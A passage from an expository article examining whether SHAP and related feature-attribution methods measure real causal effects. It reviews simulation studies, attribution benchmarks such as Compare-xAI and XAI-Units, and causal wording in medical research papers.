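| X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP gives each feature a separate value for every case, so Flaxman and colleagues had to convert these values into one effect per feature. They took each feature's overall SHAP importance, gave it the sign of the feature's correlation with the outcome, and rescaled it by the outcome's standard deviation. Overall importance is normally the average size of a feature's SHAP values, which reflects how far a typical case is from the mean. That distance is less than one standard deviation, whereas the true effect covers two.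 The gap between SHAP's 0.52 and the true effect of 1.33 is therefore mostly a difference of scale, and the useful comparisons are between the rows.

Those comparisons count against the world-level reading. A consequence of the outcome gets 0.52, the same as a direct cause, and the collider gets 0.53. In the chain, SHAP gives X₁ a value near zero, because X₁ doesn't improve the prediction once X₂ is an input. SHAP handles the confounder well, but only because Z is also an input.

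FADO separates the causes from the other features in every row, though it underestimates their effects by 30 to 50 percent. It can distinguish X₁ → Y from Y → X₁ because the two directions produce different data distributions when the noise isn't normally distributed.

### Plain correlation does at least as well as SHAP

Flaxman and colleagues next generated 500 new causal models in each of eight settings. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the true effects. DirectLiNGAM is the algorithm that Martin and Haufe used to recover causal graphs from data.

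| Setting | Features | SHAP | Plain correlation | DirectLiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, normal noise | 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Linear, other noise | 5 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Linear, other noise | 8 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Linear, other noise | 13 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Polynomial | 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
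| Hidden common cause | 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Mixed data types | 5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

In all eight settings, correlating each feature with the outcome ranks features by their effects at least as well as SHAP values do, and it doesn't require a model. One reason, suggested by the chain, may be that X₁ and X₂ both correlate with the outcome, while a predictive model needs only X₂.

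If SHAP got its signs from the correlations here too, the conversion probably helped it. Ordinary regression coefficients, which have their own signs, did worse than SHAP in every setting. However, a single number per feature discards what SHAP shows about individual cases. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes tests in which researchers directly changed features inside a language model. Attributions for individual cases contained some information about the direction of an effect, which averaging destroyed. But most of the measured links between attributions and effects were not statistically significant after correction. Agreement among attribution methods also did not indicate whether they agreed with the effects.

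The version of SHAP seems to matter little. Flaxman and colleagues used TreeSHAP's older procedure, and when they tried marginal TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, the correlations with the true effects differed by no more than 0.09. However, none of the three estimates conditional SHAP well when features are dependent, so the experiment doesn't test conditional SHAP.

Even with the right causal graph, a method that explains the model can fail to track real effects closely. In five families of simulations, Flaxman and colleagues computed causal Shapley values from the true causal model. These values had correlations of 0.52 to 0.77 with the true effects, not much better than the 0.55 to 0.67 for plain correlation. Do-Shapley values, which use the outcome instead of the prediction, reached 0.94 to 0.98 with the same information.

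FADO's scores come from simulations of the same kinds as its training data, so they reflect favorable conditions. When the features came from real datasets and the outcomes were simulated, its correlation with the true effects fell to between 0.48 and 0.70, compared with 0.18 to 0.52 for plain correlation.

Flaxman and colleagues also used a light tunnel, a physical device whose settings experimenters can change one at a time. One feature is a passive sensor with no effect on the outcome. They write that SHAP ranks this sensor highest, but in their published figures FADO ranks it first and SHAP ranks it third, after the blue and green settings, which do have the largest effects.

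### A leak in a marketing experiment

In a 2008 marketing experiment, a company randomly assigned customers to receive an email about men's merchandise or no email, and recorded who visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues took the data on 42,613 customers and added several columns that had no effect on visits. One was a leak, a noisy copy of the outcome. Real datasets contain similar columns, such as the number of pages a customer viewed.

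The leak let a model predict visits almost perfectly. The leak's SHAP importance was 3.67, and the next most important feature had 0.13. The email's importance was 0.09, the same as a column of random numbers, although the email was the only feature the company had randomized.

FADO made the same mistake. It estimated the leak's effect as 1.03 when the true effect was 0, and the email's as −0.01 when the trial had found 0.22. Flaxman and colleagues had defined success as matching the trial's result for the email and estimating about zero for the added columns. FADO failed that test, although its estimates for the random columns were close to zero. The error recurred in tests that combined real features with simulated outcomes, where FADO's average estimate for a leak ranged from 0.35 to 1.12.

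FADO looked better on 124 other randomized trials, where its estimates of the treatment's effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' results. But randomization makes the association between treatment and outcome equal to the effect, so these trials can't show whether FADO can distinguish causation from association.

### The same data from opposite causes

Some mistakes are unavoidable for any method that uses only the data. Flaxman and colleagues give an example with two normally distributed variables that have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X is 1.2 if X causes Y, and 0 if Y causes X. The data look the same in both cases, so collecting more records doesn't help.

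A method that sees only these data must therefore give the same estimate, g, in both cases. Its squared error is (g − 1.2)² if X causes Y and g² if Y causes X. The average of the two errors is

½(g − 1.2)² + ½g² = (g − 0.6)² + 0.36

so at least one of them is 0.36 or more. An estimate of 0.6 reaches this limit, but it is wrong whichever way the arrow points. The estimate from correlation, 1.2, is exactly right if X causes Y and has a squared error of 1.44 if Y causes X. Always answering zero has the opposite strengths.

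SHAP values can't distinguish the two cases. With a perfect model and X as the only feature, someone with X = 1 has a SHAP value of +0.6 in both, but raising X from 0 to 1 would raise Y by 0.6 in one case and not change Y in the other. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) relates Shapley values to conditional independence, and the patterns of independence are identical in the two cases.

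To do better, a method needs information from outside the data, such as an experiment, a causal graph or an assumption about the noise. FADO gets its assumptions from the simulations it was trained on. These help less when the noise is normally distributed, which is why its score falls from 0.98 to 0.79 for linear models with five features. Its error bars also understate the uncertainty. In linear models where the data can't show the causal direction, its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect of a genuine cause only 25 percent of the time.

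### Effects on the model's output

Causal Shapley values did much better in the October 2026 benchmark from *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which has a different target. It compares attributions with the effect of a real feature on the model's output F, for one case at a time:

E[ F | do(Xᵢ = xᵢ), other roots ] − E[ F | do(Xᵢ = bᵢ), other roots ]

Here bᵢ is a baseline value, and the roots are the features that no other feature causes. When a feature changes, the features it affects change too.

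The simulated datasets had 100 to 1,000 features, and the outcome was a weighted sum of a random fifth of them plus noise. The model was a lasso. For the roots, causal integrated gradients ranked the effects almost perfectly and causal Shapley values were close behind, while conditional SHAP did much worse. The comparison favored the two causal methods because they were given the simulation's true equations, whereas conditional SHAP had to assume that the features were normally distributed, and many were not.

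Suppose a model adds x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always set equal to x₁. Both average 0 but are 1 in this case, so the output is 2 above average. Changing x₁ to 0 would also change x₂ and lower the output by 2, while changing only x₂ to 0 would lower it by 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the output | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 2 | 0 |

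*Causal Integrated Gradients* argues that the zero for x₂ is correct because x₂ contributes nothing beyond x₁. But by the benchmark's own definition, x₂ has an effect of 1. The effects of x₁ and x₂ sum to 3, so no method whose shares add up to 2 can match both. The emphasis on roots suits a biologist looking for the gene at the start of a chain, but it would mislead one who can only change a gene further along.

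These results are consistent with the low scores that Flaxman and colleagues found for causal Shapley values. In the October benchmark, the outcome comes after all the features, so an effect on an accurate model's output is close to an effect on the outcome. Flaxman and colleagues also use consequences of the outcome as features, and intervening on one of these changes the model's output but not the outcome.

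### When a SHAP value matches a real effect

SHAP values do state real effects if four conditions hold:

- The features are independent of one another.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both a feature and the outcome.
- The outcome does not affect any of the features.
- The model accurately predicts the average outcome for every combination of feature values.

Forcing a group of features S to their values then has the same result as observing those values, and

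E[ Y | do(x_S) ] = E[ Y | x_S ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where X_R stands for the remaining features. Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and do-Shapley values are therefore all equal.

SHAP values can track the true effect of one feature even if they don't for others. In the subscription example, the regional economy is independent of the other features and of the customers' unrecorded need, so its SHAP values follow its true effect. An analyst can check for correlations with the other measured features, but can rule out a hidden cause only through knowledge of the business. Dillon and colleagues point out that features this independent are uncommon unless someone has run an experiment.

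Random assignment provides that independence for the assigned feature, as long as all the other columns date from before the assignment. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets an email, and the email raises everyone's chance of a visit by 6 percentage points. The email's SHAP value is then +3 for recipients and −3 for everyone else, and the difference between the two is the effect. If the analyst adds a column for whether the customer clicked a link in the email, most of the credit can shift to the click.

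Another approach is to construct independent features. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* describes medical records in terms of statistically independent sources, trains models to tell malignant nodules from benign ones, and treats a source's SHAP values as its causal effects for each patient. It then compares the top 20 inferred causes with a reference list. This comparison with outside knowledge is essential because independence among the sources meets only the first condition. A source could still be a consequence of the cancer or share an unrecorded cause with it.

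### Causal wording in medical research

Medical records rarely meet all four conditions, yet SHAP is popular with medical researchers. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a scoping review, found that 22 studies, about a third, used explanation methods, and 21 of those used SHAP. The reviewers write that the methods clarified "the direction of the relationship with the outcome". The tutorial's discount example shows that this direction can be wrong when read as a causal effect.

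These figures measure how often researchers use SHAP, not how often they misread it. The misreading clearly occurs, but its frequency is unknown. Sarpong and Commey list three unsupported statements that they say have all appeared in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution, and that it matters more than another feature for the underlying phenomenon. Defenders of the model-level reading would accept a version of the first. Sarpong and Commey don't say how many papers make such statements. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an article on methods for medical researchers, warns that people often read important features as causes of disease and that authors may do so without noticing, but gives no count either.

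Individual papers show how easily causal wording gets in, even when the researchers know better:

- The title of *Unraveling the Impact of Serum Zinc Levels on Chronic Kidney Disease* promises an impact, while its methods section says that the SHAP results are not evidence of causal importance.
- *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about brain hemorrhage, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which warns that SHAP does not infer causality.
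- *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits another team with using SHAP to reveal a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and heart disease.

Other papers are more careful. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, explains that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth. The SHAP project's own warning is also old; the blog *What I Read* (2021) linked to a version of the tutorial in June 2021.

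A disclaimer may not stop readers from drawing causal conclusions. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* (2025), published in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, argues that causal interpretation is hard to avoid and can do harm in two ways. Doctors may take an explanation that fits their beliefs as confirmation of them, or they may reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. For example, they could reject a model that correctly uses breakfast to interpret a glucose reading. The article recommends that doctors base their trust on rigorous validation and on studies of whether a model improves medical decisions.

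## Whether any test can stand outside the dispute

A simulation can show that a SHAP value differs from a real effect, but this counts against a method only if someone offered it as a measure of real effects. Belaid and colleagues hoped to avoid such arguments by admitting only undebatable tests to Compare-xAI. They describe eight of their tests in detail, and the 2023 version of the benchmark adds one more. The table compares each test's expected answer with the exact values of marginal and conditional SHAP.

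| Test | Expected answer | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough and fever | Equal importance | Agrees | Agrees |
| Cough and fever, with 10 extra points for cough | Cough ranks higher | Agrees | Agrees |
| A and (B or C) | A ranks first | Agrees if the data are balanced | Agrees if the data are balanced |
| Handwritten digits | Zero for pixels that are always black | Agrees | Agrees |
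| Unused feature | Zero | Agrees | Disagrees if the feature is informative |
| Hidden racial bias | Race ranks first | Disagrees | Probably agrees |
| Two identical features | Only one gets credit | Depends on the model | Disagrees |
| x₀ + x₁, independent but unevenly distributed | Equal importance | Disagrees if one is more uneven | Disagrees if one is more uneven |
| x₀ + x₁, dependent but evenly distributed | Equal importance | Agrees | Agrees |

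### Tests that almost everyone accepts

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree on the two cough-and-fever tests, but other methods can conflict with the second, which requires cough to rank higher than fever. Létoffé and colleagues' corrected scores give a feature credit only for helping to guarantee a prediction. The program's output for a patient with both symptoms is 90, and neither symptom alone guarantees anything close to that, so each gets 1/2. Do-Shapley values give both symptoms zero if the disease causes them, which passes the first test and fails the second. Neither result is a strong objection to the second test, because it concerns how far each symptom moves the program's output, and these two methods measure something else.

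The test rule "A and (B or C)" has the same logic as Kumar and colleagues' beetle example. Belaid and colleagues expect every method to rank A first. Suppose that A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. For a record in which all three are true, A gets a SHAP value of 0.46, and B and C get 0.08 each. But if A is true in 90 percent of records and B and C in 10 percent each, A gets 0.07, and B and C get 0.38 each. SHAP therefore reliably gives the expected ranking only if the data are reasonably balanced.

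The digits test requires an attribution of zero for pixels that are black in every image. Both versions of SHAP give zero, since filling in such a pixel from the data always makes it black again. In ordinary training, the adjustment to a weight is proportional to its input, so if black is coded as 0, the weights on these pixels keep their random starting values unless something else shrinks them. Belaid and colleagues' explanation that the network learns not to rely on these pixels is therefore not quite right, and turning one of them white could change the prediction. Someone who wants to know how the network would treat damaged images has a reason to reject the zero.

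### Tests that take sides

The test for an unused feature comes from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). In its example, nearly all records have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often. One extremely rare record has x = 5 and y = 5. The model outputs y² and ignores x, so its output for the rare record is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Knowing either feature identifies this record, so conditional SHAP splits the 22.5-point difference equally and assigns 11.25 to x, while marginal SHAP assigns x zero.

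Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional SHAP could mislead a fairness auditor into thinking a program uses a feature it ignores. They prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with the values of one chosen comparison case. Belaid and colleagues describe the test as showing that conditional SHAP violates the dummy property while Baseline Shapley satisfies it. It is hard to call a test undebatable when it was chosen to separate two definitions. The test would be neutral only if the unused feature were independent of the others.

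Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample to linearity uses the same data. Belaid and colleagues left it out because they thought both failures had the same cause, and the arithmetic supports them. For the rare record, y gets 22.5 from the model y² when it is the only feature listed, and nothing from the model x, where it isn't listed. When both features are listed for the sum y² + x, y gets only 13.25. But if both features are listed for every model, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. Linearity therefore holds, and the apparent failure comes from conditional SHAP giving credit to features the model doesn't use.

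The test with hidden racial bias instead favors conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP does badly because it mostly runs the model on altered records, for which the predictions are fair, and computing the values exactly doesn't raise the score. Conditional SHAP would at least use the biased predictions if it filled in missing features from matching real records, though features correlated with race would share the credit. If the unused feature in the other test is informative, neither version of SHAP can pass both tests.

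For the test with identical features, the score is

1 − (smaller importance) / (larger importance)

so a method gets full marks for crediting only one of the two and no marks for crediting them equally. Conditional SHAP always credits them equally. Marginal SHAP follows the model, and a tree model has no reason to prefer one copy to the other. As Raskutti and colleagues explain, the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If the trees happen to use only one copy, marginal SHAP passes. If they use both equally, it fails for describing them correctly. A user might well prefer a short list of features, but that is a preference about presentation.

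### Equal terms with unequal shares

The two remaining tests use a model that adds two yes-or-no features. Suppose a program gives applicants one point for having a passport and one for having a bank account. Half of all applicants have a passport and, independently, 90 percent have an account. The average score is 1.4. For someone with both, SHAP assigns 0.5 to the passport and 0.1 to the account, although each adds one point to the score.

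This is essentially Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample to symmetry. They use features that equal 1 or 2, and the attributions for the input (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q, where p and q are the features' probabilities of being 2. They worry that users will conclude the model treats the two features differently. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value farther from its average should get more credit for moving the prediction away from the average, and that a value exactly at its average should get none.

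Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the question is why this applicant scored above average. Having a bank account is common, so it explains little. Sundararajan and Najmi's formal definition of symmetry also requires equal shares only if the two features have equal values in the comparison case. They note that for a linear model with independent features, conditional SHAP equals Baseline Shapley with the feature averages as the comparison case. Those averages are unequal here, so their definition doesn't require equal shares. But their warning to users is still sound, because many people would read unequal shares as unequal treatment.

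Compare-xAI can also score the overall importance of each feature, which is usually the average size of its SHAP values. A feature that equals 1 with probability p has a SHAP value of 1 − p when it is 1 and −p when it is 0. The average size is therefore

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

and the other feature's is 2q(1 − q). With p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, these are 0.5 and 0.18, yet the test requires equal importance. Exact Shapley values fail, while a method that reports the model's slopes passes because both slopes are 1.

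The two importances are equal only if p = q or p = 1 − q. Belaid and colleagues describe the data as non-uniform and independent but don't give the probabilities, so their description doesn't settle whether SHAP can pass. Exact Shapley values and three faster versions all score 84.3 percent for stability, the category that includes this test. LIME and MAPLE, which fit local linear models, score 99.7 and 100. The identical Shapley scores suggest that these programs' results differ systematically from an expected answer, rather than through random error. But the category includes other tests, and the averages don't show which test lowered the scores.

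Belaid and colleagues credit both x₀ + x₁ tests to a paper by Janzing and colleagues, which they also cite for their example of a debatable explanation. In that paper, Janzing and colleagues reject the answer that counts as correct in the uneven version.

The dependent version is less controversial at first sight. Let each feature be 1 half the time, and let the two agree in 80 percent of records. The data are then symmetric, so marginal and conditional SHAP must both give the features equal importance. A causal graph can break the symmetry:

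| Method | Importance of x₀ | Importance of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Causal Shapley values, if X₀ causes X₁ | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Causal Shapley values, if X₁ causes X₀ | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Causal Shapley values, if a hidden variable causes both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same dataset and model, but reversing the causal arrow reverses the ranking, because intervening on a cause also changes its effect.

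### What a test has to specify

Belaid and colleagues' rule takes only the dataset and the model as given. The table shows that these aren't enough to determine how the features rank as causes of the model's output, let alone as causes of a real outcome.

An attribution test therefore has to specify the quantity to explain, whether the explanation concerns one case or an average, the value function and, for causal methods, the graph. Once a test is defined as "causal Shapley values of the model's output, with X₀ causing X₁", the answers 0.65 and 0.41 follow by arithmetic, so people can dispute whether they are useful but not whether they are correct.

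Naming the value function does not fully specify it. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 or both 1, equally often. Drawing the two features together from the data gives an average output of 1/2. Drawing each separately gives 1/4, because the two values often differ and their product is then 0. The output for the input (1, 1) is 1, so the shares must add up to 1/2 under the first procedure and 3/4 under the second. Both procedures ignore the known features when filling in the missing ones, so two programs could produce different results that are both labelled marginal SHAP.

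A test that specifies all this checks whether a program matches its stated definition. It doesn't help a user decide which definition to use, and an inventor could choose one that is easy to satisfy. Such tests also undermine a single ranking of methods. Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless they have the same target, whereas Compare-xAI averages each method's test results into one score.

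### Models built by hand

Lee and colleagues use hand-built networks in XAI-Units, so a failed test can't be blamed on the model having learned something unexpected. But these networks don't always determine which attribution is correct.

One test uses a classifier with some irrelevant features. The classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The irrelevant features add the same amount to every raw score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, raw scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73 percent, and so do scores of 5 and 4. The test penalizes explanations that give these features large attributions. Whether that is fair depends on which output the analyst wants to explain. It is fair for the probability, but an explanation of the first class's raw score should attribute the increase from 2 to 5 to these features.

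Another test uses a heart rate of zero, which obviously matters to a patient's diagnosis but can receive zero credit from a method because the input is zero. Lee and colleagues want a nonzero attribution. SHAP should normally give one, because zero is far from the average heart rate, but a method that uses zero as its comparison value can't. The test is persuasive because few doctors would choose a stopped heart as the normal case, but its answer still depends on a judgment about what counts as normal.

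Lee and colleagues list correct attributions as available for simple AND and OR rules but not for arbitrary logical formulas, even though they know exactly how each formula works. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that even a trivial model has two equally correct explanations. Shapley values average a feature's importance over cases around the one being explained, while minimal sufficient sets identify the features the model needs in that case alone.

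Two attribution methods can give different results even when the comparison case is agreed. Sundararajan and Najmi use a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, and compare the input (5, 1) with (0, 0). Integrated Gradients raises both numbers steadily along a straight line. The second is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Baseline Shapley switches one number at a time, and the output rises only after both switches, so each number gets 1/2. (Sundararajan and Najmi report 2.5 and −1.5 for Baseline Shapley, which doesn't follow from their formula.) The methods differ on whether the first number gets any credit, even though there is no uncertainty about the model, the data or any causal graph.

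XAI-Units is more convincing as a check on software. Lee and colleagues want developers to be able to verify that a method meets its design specification, and their tests exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. The discovery helps the library's users whatever they think attributions mean.

### Correct for what purpose?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) object to the usual order of work, in which researchers invent an algorithm and then look for uses. They propose that researchers first define what users need to know as a formal problem, then design a method, analyze it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. Improvements such as robustness would come last. Haufe also worked on cc-Shapley, the method under which breakfast no longer appeared to protect against diabetes.

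Haufe and colleagues argue that no single explanation can serve three users who need different questions answered. A regulator may want to know whether race unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on a confounded measurement, and a developer which inputs can be removed because the model never uses them.

Their main formal criterion is the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature can get significant importance only when

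feature and outcome are statistically dependent

They consider this necessary, though not sufficient, for checking models against expert knowledge, making discoveries and finding targets for intervention.

A small example shows how SHAP violates it. Let an outcome Y and a feature X₂ be independent, each either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The other feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. When Y and X₂ are both 1, X₁ is 0, its average value. Marginal SHAP therefore gives all the credit to X₂, which on its own provides no information about Y. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/2.

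A test based on the association property would require zero attribution for X₂, although the model uses it. Compare-xAI's dummy test requires zero attribution for a feature the model doesn't use, even if that feature is a copy of a useful one. The association property would allow credit for the copy because the copy is associated with the outcome. Supporters of the two tests want to know different things, and each test is correct for its own purpose.

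The usual check of an explanation's faithfulness to a model doesn't resolve this. It removes a feature the explanation credits and counts the explanation as good if the model's performance drops. Removing X₂ makes predictions worse, so a method that credits X₂ passes. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such checks share the limits of the explanations they are meant to test.

Their own criterion is also open to dispute, because it uses each feature's association with the outcome separately. Read literally, it would rule out crediting two features that are informative only in combination. This fits poorly with their example of discovery, a disease that depends on a complex interaction of genes. A better criterion would have to allow credit for interactions and still exclude features like X₂, as cc-Shapley is meant to do with a causal graph.

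Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people wanted, so they recommend working out the definition with users and experts from several fields. They also warn that synthetic benchmarks can refute a method but only partly validate it. Their proposal wouldn't end the dispute, but each side would have to say what its numbers are for before anyone tests them.

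### What a zero can mean

Raskutti and colleagues ask when a zero correctly identifies an irrelevant feature. A feature's causal Shapley value is zero if forcing that feature never changes the average output, whichever other features are already forced. A test may therefore require zero for such a feature, but it shouldn't treat every zero as proof of irrelevance, since contributions can cancel out.

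Even the first direction can fail when Shapley's formula divides a model's accuracy among its features. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. Once we know X₃, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. But X₁ improves accuracy when it is added to a group of features that includes neither X₂ nor X₃, so it gets a nonzero share.

Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and twelve columns of random numbers. For most methods they used the true function instead of a fitted model, which keeps training errors out of the comparison. SAGE, which uses Shapley's formula to divide accuracy among the features, did worst on causal chains because it credited the earlier links. MinShap takes the smallest contribution instead of the average and gave those links zero, which is correct if the aim is to find features that add information. But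 it also gave zero to every feature in the data with pure interactions, where a feature helps only if its partner is present.

Several of the simulated features are relevant in one sense and irrelevant in another:

| Feature | Irrelevant to | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| One part of a pure interaction | Association on its own | Added information, the model's formula, causation |
| Unused, noisy copy of a cause | Added information, the model's formula, causation | Association on its own |
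| Earlier link in a measured causal chain | Added information, the model's formula | Association on its own, causation |
| Proxy for an unmeasured cause | Causation | Association on its own, added information, the model's formula |
| Column of random numbers | All of these | None of these |

Assigning these labels requires care even when the researchers wrote the simulation. In another dataset from Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome depends on the average of two nearly identical features. They label the second feature causally irrelevant, but changing it would change the average and therefore the outcome.

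The random columns come closest to an undebatable test. If a column is independent of everything else and a hand-built model doesn't use it, marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and the causal versions all give it zero. The column belongs to no minimal sufficient set, and giving it zero satisfies Haufe and colleagues' association property. The model has to be hand-built because a trained one might learn a chance pattern in the column, and an explanation would then be right to report it.

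This test can catch a serious mistake, though it may look too easy. Sundararajan and Najmi studied conditional SHAP on records of 442 diabetes patients, with a linear model that used only three of ten features. If a patient's value for each feature is unique in the data, knowing any one value identifies that patient's record. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives all ten features equal shares, including the seven the model ignored. Adding a tiny amount of noise makes every value unique. A column of random numbers would then get as large a share as body mass index, and only someone who regarded those 442 patients as the entire population could defend that result. Counting similar patients as matches reduces the problem, but the results depend on how similar they have to be.
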